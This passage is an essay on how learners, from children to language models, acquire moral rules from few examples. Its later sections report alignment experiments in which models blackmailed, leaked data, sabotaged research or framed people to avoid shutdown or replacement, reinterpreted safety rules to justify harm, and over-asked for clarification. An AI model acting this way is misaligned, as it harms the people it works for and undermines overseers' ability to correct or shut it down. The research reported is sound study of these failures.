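In confidentiality cases, the committee could record whether the consent was valid, whether the danger was serious and whether a gentler remedy existed. This takes more work per case, and the committee has to know which steps lead to the verdict. If it records the wrong steps, the labels may not help and could lead the learner to a different rule.

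Reasoning written out step by step can provide the same kind of help. A language model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step, so it needs to learn only short steps instead of the whole rule at once. Correct written reasoning in the training data provides a label for each step. When the model is used, however, it relies on its own intermediate results, and mistakes accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step chain is right about 95% of the time and a fifty-step chain about 61%.

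The benefit of written steps is less certain if training rewards only the final verdict. The steps then have no labels, and a model can get half of the parity cases right by guessing. Giving the model part of a correct chain to complete shortens the remaining search. Experiments are needed to show whether written reasons improve moral verdicts in practice.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

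Stenseke concludes that they are, provided that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. (Stenseke also assumes that the extended Church–Turing thesis is false. The argument seems to work only if the thesis is true, since it implies that no realistic machine is dramatically faster than an ordinary computer.) The conclusion covers learning, planning, predicting other people's behaviour and logical reasoning. "Perfect" means finding the best answer to every problem that an ethical theory poses.

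For learning from labelled cases, this conclusion is plausible but not very informative. Even with unlimited computing time, a learner that has seen only some of the cases can guarantee only that its error rate is probably small. The hardness results describe how computing time grows as problems get larger, so they don't show that a problem of a fixed size, such as the twenty-question form, is out of reach.

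Stenseke accepts that learning can succeed in practice even where the theory looks discouraging, and advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow. On this view, the main difficulty in moral machine learning is justifying the moral assumptions that make learning possible, not the computation. The results on computation support this, because decision lists and labelled steps save so much computation only by having the teacher tell the learner something about the structure of the rule in advance, and if the teacher is wrong, the learner may just find a bad rule faster.

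## Choosing the assumptions that narrow the candidates: what human moral learning shows

A teacher who cannot label thousands of cases has to supply assumptions instead. Children's moral learning is a natural place to look for good assumptions, because children learn fine moral distinctions from a few patchy examples. Researchers disagree about what narrows the candidate rules for children, particularly whether it is innate.

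### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Moral nativists think that many of the assumptions that narrow the candidates are innate. Two of the best known, John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer, adapt Noam Chomsky's argument about language. Children learn rules of grammar that the sentences they hear don't determine, so Chomsky concluded that part of the grammar must be innate. He called this gap in the evidence the *poverty of the stimulus*.

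The moral version starts with what people know. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports that children have a subtle understanding of rules by age three and can sometimes learn a new one from a single demonstration. People also arrive at distinctions that hardly anyone teaches them. Many would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. The principle of double effect would explain this, since it treats harm used as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Mikhail's other examples include the duty to rescue and the ban on unreasonable risks.

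Children seem to get little evidence by comparison. Parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and when they do, it is mostly "no!" or "don't!". Children also hear little about what a rule doesn't cover. A boy scolded for taking a toy usually isn't told whether he may stand by while his sister takes it.

Mikhail infers that people have an innate moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles that sort actions by features such as cause, intention and side effect. His argument shows that moral learners rely on something besides the examples, but the no free lunch theorem already implies this for any successful learner. The argument doesn't show that what they rely on is innate or specific to morality.

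### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that learners can narrow the candidate rules largely through general-purpose statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) bases its account on the *size principle*, which psychologists already used to explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that allows the fewest possible examples becomes the most probable, other things being equal.

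*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, getting less than six every time. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it is about 459 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Suppose a narrow moral rule, "do not cause this", forbids 10 kinds of case, and a broad one, "do not cause or allow this", forbids those 10 and another 10. A child sees five violations, and in all of them someone caused the outcome.

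1. If the narrow rule is correct, and each of its violations is equally likely to come up, any particular one has a probability of 1/10.
2. If the broad rule is correct, the same violation has a probability of 1/20.
3. Five independent violations therefore have a probability of (1/10)⁵ under the narrow rule and (1/20)⁵ under the broad one.
4. The ratio is 2⁵ = 32, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1.

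A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely would now be about 97% confident in the narrow one, even though no one had said that allowing the outcome is permissible. If the broad rule were correct, it would be unlikely for all five violations to be of the same type.

The size principle differs from a preference for short rules. When only Glerks have got into trouble, it favours "Glerks may not wear ribbons" over the shorter "nobody may wear ribbons", because the longer rule forbids less.

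### Where the examples come from

The 32 to 1 ratio depends on the assumption that the examples are drawn from violations of the correct rule. In learning theory, someone usually draws a case without regard to the rule, and then the teacher labels it.

Suppose there are 40 kinds of case, including 20 that neither rule forbids. The chance of drawing any particular kind is 1/40 whichever rule is correct. If both rules forbid that kind, its label is "wrong" under either rule, so drawing five such cases does not change the odds between the rules.

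Random labelled cases settle the question differently, by eliminating the broad rule. A quarter of them will be cases of allowing, and the first of these, labelled "permissible", is enough to rule it out. Five random cases have about a 76% chance of including one, and seventeen have a 99% chance. A learner therefore has to know how its teacher chose the cases, because that determines whether the same five labels are strong evidence or no evidence.

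The size principle could help a learner choose between two rules about confidences. The short rule from the general practice, which permits disclosure only with explicit consent or a legal requirement, forbids disclosure in 262,144 possible cases. The target rule forbids it in 196,608 of those. If the teacher shows only wrongful disclosures, drawn uniformly from the cases the target rule forbids, each example favours the target rule over the short one by 4 to 3. Seventeen examples favour it by more than 100 to 1, even though none of them shows a disclosure that protected someone.

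But some rules are even narrower. One forbids only the seventeen disclosures the learner has seen, and the size principle favours it over the target rule by an enormous margin. A learner can use the principle safely only if something else has already excluded such rules or made them very improbable.

The sampling assumption can also be false without anyone noticing. A hospital's complaint file may record many disclosures but no failures to warn, because people who weren't warned often don't find out that anyone knew of the danger. A learner that treats the file as a fair sample of violations will conclude that silence is never wrong.

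### Experiments with invented rules

Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people new rules through examples. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, reports that when the example violations were actions that caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with similar effects, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They extended it to omissions only when the examples included omissions.

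The size principle predicts this, but so does an innate preference for rules about actions. A sharper test keeps the examples the same and changes how surprising they would be if the rule were broad. Partington and colleagues ran such a test with rules that might apply to one group or to everyone. They showed 480 adults an island where two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule.

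If that group is small, four violators of a general ban on ribbons would be very unlikely to all come from it. The table compares the adults' judgments with those of an ideal learner that starts with even odds and treats the four violators as independent random draws.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Odds in favour of "this group only" | Ideal learner's confidence that the other group is exempt | Adults' judgments that it is exempt |
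| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 72% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 61% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 52% |

The adults' judgments shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. Partington and colleagues suggest that a bias towards inclusive rules may explain this. Inattention may explain some of the gap, since participants applied the rule to another ribbon-wearer from the violators' own group only about 90% of the time. Some may also have doubted that the violators in the video were chosen at random, which would make a weaker inference reasonable.

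The same experiment with 120 children supports Nichols's account less well. Seven- and eight-year-olds considered the size of the group. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whichever group the violators came from, although their own descriptions of the rule were somewhat sensitive to the evidence. Other studies have found that three- and four-year-olds can use this kind of statistical information to work out what someone likes. So young children seem able to use such information, but it is less clear that they use it to learn the scope of rules, and the nativists' examples include children as young as three.

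### Expectations carried over from earlier rules

A single example shouldn't settle much. With the narrow and broad rules, one violation only turns even odds into 2 to 1. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 experiments needed only one violation to infer that a rule concerned only what people do, not what they allow. The participants seem to have expected rules of this kind before they saw any examples.

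A nativist can say that the expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people acquire it from the other rules they have learned, most of which are about actions. They call it an *overhypothesis*, Goodman's term for a generalisation about generalisations. For example, if every bag of marbles you have opened contained only one colour, but the colour varied between bags, then after drawing one blue marble from a new bag you can reasonably expect the rest to be blue.

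They tested this in three studies:

- In the first, participants learned either three "act-based" rules, which prohibited producing an outcome, or three "consequence-based" rules, which also prohibited allowing it. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome.
- In the second, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Three made them more likely to expect another.
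- The third used laws. Some participants saw examples of strict liability, under which people are responsible even for accidents, and were then more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

A simple model shows why three rules should count for more than one. Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible proportion of consequence-based rules as equally likely. After seeing one consequence-based rule, it should assign a probability of 2/3 to the next rule being consequence-based too. After seeing three, it should assign 4/5. But adults have already learned many act-based rules, and if they pooled those with the rules in the experiment, three exceptions would hardly matter. So the participants probably treated the experiment's rules as a separate family.

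The studies show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, since an innate bias could also be adjustable. For someone training a machine, the origin of the bias in humans matters less than the fact that earlier rules affect how a learner interprets later examples. A system that has learned several data-protection rules under which accidental leaks count as breaches may need only a few examples to conclude that accidentally revealing a confidence is also a breach, but it may draw that conclusion even when it is false.

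Learners also need a default for actions that no rule mentions, because with the wrong default they would misjudge every such action. Mikhail holds that people assume these actions are permitted, and that this assumption is innate. May explains that Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), agrees that people assume this but thinks they could learn it from how others teach. If a helpful teacher lists only what is forbidden, everything else is presumably allowed. By contrast, medical guidance on confidentiality lists the grounds for disclosure and treats any other disclosure as wrong.

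### Are the rules in the experiments too simple?

Mikhail objects that the experiments concern rules far simpler than the ones children acquire. A ban on ribbons has one condition, whereas ordinary morality includes prohibitions of assault and theft, with excuses and justifications such as self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistake. The prohibition of unreasonable risk and the principle of double effect are harder still, because applying them means comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead. Mikhail thinks nothing in the experiments shows that anyone could learn such principles by statistical inference from everyday examples.

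He also points out that Nichols takes for granted the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrongness, and the list of candidate rules. Nichols admits that he doesn't explain where these concepts come from. And showing that children could learn a rule statistically isn't enough to refute nativists, who usually claim that such learning is improbable, not impossible.

A partial reply is that the size principle doesn't always favour narrow rules, because a single violation outside the narrow rule eliminates it. May notes that Nichols can therefore allow for broad rules, which he thinks are very common, since people often wrong each other by leaving debts unpaid or forgetting to apologise. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a patient's notes on a train violates confidentiality without telling anyone anything. May suggests that children learn many exceptions from experience. For example, they may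 notice that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

Perhaps, then, children build up a complex rule one exception at a time. But the experiments described here didn't test this, and it still wouldn't explain the concepts. Mikhail's objection seems right on this point. A learner can use the size principle to choose between "do not cause" and "do not cause or allow" only if it already has both rules in mind.

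A programmer can supply the concepts, as in the twenty questions about confidences, and a language model may get them from its pretraining. So a teacher can take a structured list of candidates from the nativists and a way of choosing among them from Nichols, without settling their dispute about children.

### Learning how much other people count

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a model along these lines for one part of morality, how to weigh different people's interests. The model assumes that a person's choices depend partly on the welfare of others, with different weights for family, friends, strangers and so on, so learning morality means working out the weights.

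For example, a girl sees her mother give up 3 units of welfare so that an uncle can gain 5, then refuse to do the same for a stranger who would also gain 5. If the mother's choices reflect her values exactly, she weights the uncle's welfare at least 0.6 times as much as her own, and the stranger's at most 0.6 times as much. The girl can now predict choices that involve other relatives, different amounts or several people at once, which she couldn't do by memorising who received what.

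Real choices are noisier than this, so the model uses *hierarchical Bayesian inference*. It estimates individual people's values and the general pattern behind them at the same time, so evidence about one person also improves its estimates for others. The model assumes, in a small concession to nativism, that the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight are universal and don't have to be learned.

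Working out what other people value doesn't determine what the learner should value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners also move towards the values of people they care about and try to make their principles consistent with their feelings about particular individuals. Someone who looks down on a group but comes to love one of its members may end up valuing the whole group more. May gives a similar account of the change in American attitudes to gay people, in which many people found that someone they already loved was gay and resolved the inconsistency by changing their general view. May considers this quite different from statistical learning of rules.

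### Assumptions and data in the Moral Machine

Data from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, can be used to measure how many fewer cases a learner needs when it makes a given assumption. Players decide which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and some pedestrians are crossing illegally. The game has collected about forty million decisions.

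Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a hierarchical Bayesian model to decisions from the Moral Machine. They described each outcome by 18 abstract features, such as "old" or "female", and assumed that each player gives every feature a weight. They also assumed that players' weights are normally distributed around their group's average. The model learned from eight decisions per player and predicted another five.

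Eight decisions per player are too few to determine 18 weights, so a version that treated every player separately gained nothing as the number of players rose from 4 to 128. The hierarchical model kept improving over that range, as the total number of training decisions rose from 32 to 1,024, because it also used the other players' decisions to estimate each player's weights.

If the assumption about the group is wrong, a more flexible learner may do better. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) compared a neural network with the Bayesian model on simulated players, so that the distribution of their values could be controlled. The network trained on 25 to 2,000 players, with eight decisions each, and its accuracy generally rose with the number of players. The network beat the Bayesian model when the values were skewed instead of normally distributed. But a somewhat wrong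 assumption can still be better than none, since even on the skewed values the Bayesian model did better than a method that assumed nothing about the distribution.

The trade-off also appears in real decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared several simple models with a neural network on about 12.5 million decisions about pedestrians. The models learned from 80% of the decisions, and the table shows how many of the rest they predicted correctly.

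| What the model assumes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All characters count equally | 57.1% |
| Humans count equally, and so do animals, but the two can differ | 63.0% |
| Each kind of character has its own value | 73.2% |
| As above, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| As above, with six contrasts such as "humans against animals" and "old against young" | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

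With small samples, the simple models were more accurate than the network. They did well when trained on about as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment would produce, and the network overtook them only at around 100,000. An ethics committee that spent an hour on each case would need about 48 years to label that many. Giving the network the six contrasts improved its accuracy on smaller samples but made no difference on large ones, apparently because it could then learn them from the data.

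In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, a fuller version of the work, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) kept adding principles until the simple model matched the network at 76.8% on a slightly larger set of decisions. They found the principles by looking for dilemmas where the two disagreed most. This method could help other teachers, since a flexible learner with plenty of data can reveal which assumptions a readable rule is missing. But it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed the first time, because the network has to learn from them before anyone can see what it has found.

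### Why a useful assumption still needs a moral defence

One principle that improved the predictions was that the car should save humans rather than animals. The model then made errors about criminals, so Agrawal and colleagues added a separate principle for them. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose to save a criminal instead of a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other people. A model that gives criminals less protection than other humans therefore predicts people's choices better, but this does not justify building the exception into a car.

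An assumption that lets a learner pick up moral rules from few examples is itself a moral commitment, and needs defending as one. This is true even of the size principle, which looks purely statistical but can lead to bad moral conclusions. Suppose all the complaints that a hospital has upheld about breaches of confidence came from private patients, who make up a fifth of its patients. If a learner treats these as a fair sample of breaches, each complaint multiplies by five the odds that only private patients are owed confidentiality, so five complaints multiply them by 3,125. But the true explanation may be that other patients don't know how to complain.

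*Learning social rules* accepts that it can be rational to learn a rule in this way, but says that learning a rule doesn't justify it. We should also ask what the rule is for and whether it serves that purpose. A law that lets men vote but not women fails this test, since any purpose that applied only to men would seem arbitrary. The paper suggests that the distinction between acts and omissions might fail too. Nichols can answer that rules about actions are easier to follow and enforce, but both the objection and this answer appeal to something that isn't in the examples.

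People can also judge a rule by what happens when they follow it. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants 13 realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. Participants saw the consequences after each decision and shifted towards whichever approach had been producing better results. Verdicts alone can't provide this feedback, but learning from it still requires moral assumptions, because somebody has to decide which results are better.

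Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system that learns its morality entirely from data can be right only by luck. Even if good data gives it true moral beliefs, it would have learned the opposite ones just as readily from bad data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cancer". Olson thinks such a system should treat a troll's remark as evidence of what some people believe, not of what is right. To do this, it needs moral first principles that the data cannot overturn.

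The hospital example shows why he insists on the last point. A teacher might try to protect the system by starting it with odds of a million to one against any rule that covers only private patients. Nine complaints would reverse those odds. Excluding such rules altogether would be safer, but then no evidence could correct the exclusion if it were a mistake.

Olson considers the objection that built-in principles also depend on luck, since they come from whoever wrote them. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of a particular society, which is plausible, but such principles also exclude fewer candidates. "Do not harm people" would be acceptable almost anywhere, yet it rules out few policies about keeping confidences, because both speaking and staying quiet can do harm. "Respect a competent adult's refusal even if she may die" rules out many more policies, but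 thoughtful people disagree about it.

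## Teaching with verdicts, written rules or reasons: experiments on language models

A language model has already learned from text how people use most ordinary words, so a teacher can use those words to supply it with assumptions. The teacher can show it verdicts on cases, state rules, give reasons, or combine these. Since 2024, AI developers and academics have run experiments that compare these options. Most measure how a model behaves, for example whether it leaks data to avoid being replaced, and only a few concern the kind of moral dilemmas philosophers discuss.

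### What pretraining contributes

A model picks up distinctions in pretraining, as it learns to predict vast amounts of general text. Labelled cases may then only have to show which of these distinctions the teacher means. Pretraining is therefore an inductive bias, and a good one can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. One version of the PAC formula gives more plausible rules shorter codes, and rules with shorter codes need fewer cases. With a 40-bit code for the target rule about confidences, 647 cases were enough. If pretraining made that rule so plausible that its code took only two bits, 120 would be enough. Even with a perfect bias, the formula would still require 93 cases, the number needed to check a single rule. Nobody knows how to measure these code lengths in a real model, so the figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

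The bias also determines what a model does in situations that its later training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, but in the tests they worked as agents, using tools such as email. The researchers concluded that the models had fallen back on what they learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

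Two findings support this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, totalling 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

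### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI and other developers usually taught safety standards by fine-tuning their models on large sets of labelled examples, and each model had to infer the standards behind the labels. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Deliberative Alignment* that this method uses data inefficiently and makes it hard for models to handle unfamiliar situations.

Some developers had already written their standards down, but used the document only to produce labels. This is like an ethics committee that consults the official guidance on every case and then gives a junior doctor nothing but the verdicts. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the text of the guidance:

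1. A model with no safety training receives a request together with the relevant policy. It writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then answers.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the result several times. The lowest grade counts, because any single reading could miss a fault.
3. The developers remove the policy from the request and fine-tune the first model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model now has to recall the policy for itself.
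4. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers and the grader rewards good ones. The grader doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, which gives the model less incentive to write reasoning that is misleading.

When the right response was to refuse, the trained model cited the right policy area in its reasoning 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. The training also carried over to new formats. A version trained without safety examples in code or in languages other than English still passed 97% of tests with encoded harmful requests, compared with 65% for the model without safety training. Its score on other languages rose from 44% to 69%. Adding the missing examples made no clear difference. But a harmful request in code calls for the same verdict as the same request in English, so handling a new format is easier than handling a new moral problem.

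Training a model on the policies worked better than giving it summaries of all of them during use. But none of these comparisons trained the same model on the same requests with labels alone, so they are better evidence that deliberative alignment works than that learning from labels uses data inefficiently.

### Identical cases, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether words can determine what a model learns from cases. They used a model specification, which is a document that states how a model should behave and, often, why. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on many artificial documents that discuss the specification, including memos, research reports and blog posts.

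A small demonstration used two specifications that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed them to a preference for affordable things, the other to a preference for American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on documents about a different specification, and then on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

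The cheese preferences in the chats fit both values, much as a teacher's verdicts up to 2029 fit both "permissible" and "permong". Only the documents gave the learner a reason to extend the preferences one way instead of the other.

Models that trained on the documents but not on the chats about cheese preferences showed the intended value less strongly in new areas. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to explain that the preference followed from the value. It wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training material.

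If moral rules work the same way, documents could help a learner choose between the target rule and the shorter rule that also fitted the general practice's 100 cases. Documents explaining that confidentiality has limits because silence can get people killed should make the learner more likely to choose the target rule, even though none of the labelled cases involves such a danger.

### From conversations to agents

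Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, so the model had to apply what it had learned in a very different setting. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

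| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the methods below | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to this result alone.

The second row is a baseline that copies the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out the reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show that the documents would beat the full method. The specification was also well matched to the test. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about shutdown. The model had never seen the test scenarios, but its documents had discussed the temptation they posed. In a reply to comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers say that these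 tests used models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas a model would normally be trained on the documents first.

### Counting the documents

After training on the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same level of good behaviour. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer if the conversations included written-out reasoning. These ratios exclude the documents, which came to 41 million tokens.

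Whether the method reduces the total amount of training text depends on how long the conversations are. The smallest fine-tuning set had 1,250 conversations. In a rough calculation, a tenfold reduction in the conversations needed would make this set as effective as 12,500 conversations without the documents, so the documents would replace 11,250 conversations. They would reduce the total text only if the average conversation were longer than about 3,600 tokens. With a 60-fold reduction, the threshold falls to about 560 tokens.

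Training text written by a language model is usually cheaper than expert time. If machine-written documents can replace cases that an ethics committee would need an hour each to label, using them could be worthwhile even if the total amount of text increases. Somebody should check the documents, but reading 41 million tokens at 250 words a minute would take one person about a year of full-time work, so in practice people could check only a sample.

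The advantage can also disappear. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning did equally well once there were enough conversations. By then, both methods had brought harmful actions close to zero, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

### Bare rules, sub-rules and explanations

Li and colleagues tested whether a specification should explain its rules or just state them in more detail. They compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added sub-rules until it was as long as the one with explanations. Each model trained on the same amount of text.

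Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is supposed to prevent.

| Specification | Misused rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Misused rules, Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
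| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The interpretation problem is that any rule in words has readings its author would reject. Explaining the rule can't exclude all of them, because the explanation is also made of words, but it can make some much less plausible. Someone who knows that a rule against irreversible actions exists to protect people will find it harder to use the rule as an excuse for blackmail.

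Explanations can be specific, and The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. This fits the earlier point that very abstract principles exclude few candidate rules.

### Right actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues studied the same kind of misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

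They first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on situations much like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. They gave the AI extra instructions while it wrote its responses, for example to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty, and deleted these instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in these examples too, but was more likely to discuss its values as it did so. Training on these examples worked much better, as the table shows.

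| Fine-tuning material | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases with the right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with the right action and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The contrast between 15% and 3% is the best evidence here that reasons teach something that verdicts don't, because the AI resisted the temptation in both sets of examples. The comparison isn't perfect, as the extra instructions may also have changed what the AI did instead, such as whether it reported the problem to someone. The reasoning was the explanation in the AI's visible response, since its private reasoning was switched off.

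The last row is more surprising. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI only gives advice. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, about 28 times as much. Unlike the reduction in training data from model spec midtraining, this one doesn't depend on leaving a large set of documents out of the count. It does leave out the work of producing the advice, since an AI drafted and revised each example before it entered the training set.

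### Rewriting the answers

To produce the advice, the researchers divided Anthropic's model specification for Claude, called the constitution, into sections and had Claude invent a dilemma for each. Claude then revised the dilemma and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

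Without only the revision of the dilemmas, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance. Without only the final rewriting of the answers, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. So training a model to give ethical advice achieves very little unless the advice is good.

This doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference, because rewriting an answer can improve its verdict as well as its reasons. Suppose Claude first advises a nurse to tell a patient's sister about his diagnosis, then rereads the constitution and advises her to ask the patient first. The new answer is probably better reasoned, but it also recommends a different action. An experiment could isolate the effect of the reasons by rewriting only them and keeping every recommendation the same.

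### Narrow improvements

Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits, which looked for bad behaviour in other kinds of situation. The model trained on advice did best overall in one such audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

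This is consistent with the PAC guarantee, which covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. When a model is trained on cases that resemble a test, a good score on that test no longer suggests good behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic studied its own models, using its own constitution and mostly its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that other developers may get different results. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its safety training works, although it published the failures of its earlier models too.

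### Documents at other laboratories

Anthropic's researchers also tried training on documents about the constitution. These documents and fictional stories about AIs behaving well together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The first copy did better than the others on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the three did about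 equally well on average when they worked as agents. On one benchmark about human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the first.

OpenAI used more than eight times as much text as Li and colleagues, so a shortage of documents is an unlikely explanation. But the content was different, since OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs choosing well or badly rather than the specification of the model being trained. To isolate the effect of the documents, OpenAI also left out safety fine-tuning, the stage that Li and colleagues found necessary, in which examples show the model how to apply the documents. The later training may also matter, since rewarding a model for correct mathematics does not reinforce its values.

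Other training can erase the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that an advantage gained from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. A hospital that fine-tunes a carefully taught model to write discharge letters could undo some of that teaching without noticing.

A team at Google DeepMind tried both kinds of training on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example chats improved the model's behaviour at least somewhat in all four safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training material. Training on documents helped in most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. Models from the early attempts could name their intended values but didn't reliably act on them.

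The same team found that a set of sound examples can teach a bad rule. To encourage the model to check what users wanted, they trained it on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few clear requests that the model should simply answer. Including reasons in the examples doesn't automatically prevent this. If every example of good advice contains a paragraph about privacy, a model may add one when someone asks for the pharmacy's opening hours. The team's remedies were to search the whole set for recurring patterns and to mix in ordinary conversations.

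### Statutes and precedents

Deliberative alignment relies on detailed written policies, which smaller models may handle badly. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such policies with a very short code accompanied by illustrative cases. The code asks the model to consider social norms and the law. They used each kind of guidance to generate reasoning about 500 harmful requests, then fine-tuned small models on that reasoning. Their method, CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), uses the short code and cases with reinforcement learning instead.

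The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack, in which a program either kept rewording the request or used misleading persuasion.

| Training on harmful requests | Rewording attack | Persuasion attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 37.1% | 9.0% |
| Reasoning from detailed codes | 38.0% | 15.0% |
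| Reasoning from a short code and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% |

The short code with cases beat the detailed codes here and on the other model tested, and it reduced the models' willingness to answer harmless questions less. This doesn't show that cases are better than rules, because the codes differed in length as well as in whether they included cases. The trained models were also small, and the experiments tested only whether they refused requests. Li and colleagues, who used larger models, found that adding sub-rules to a specification helped.

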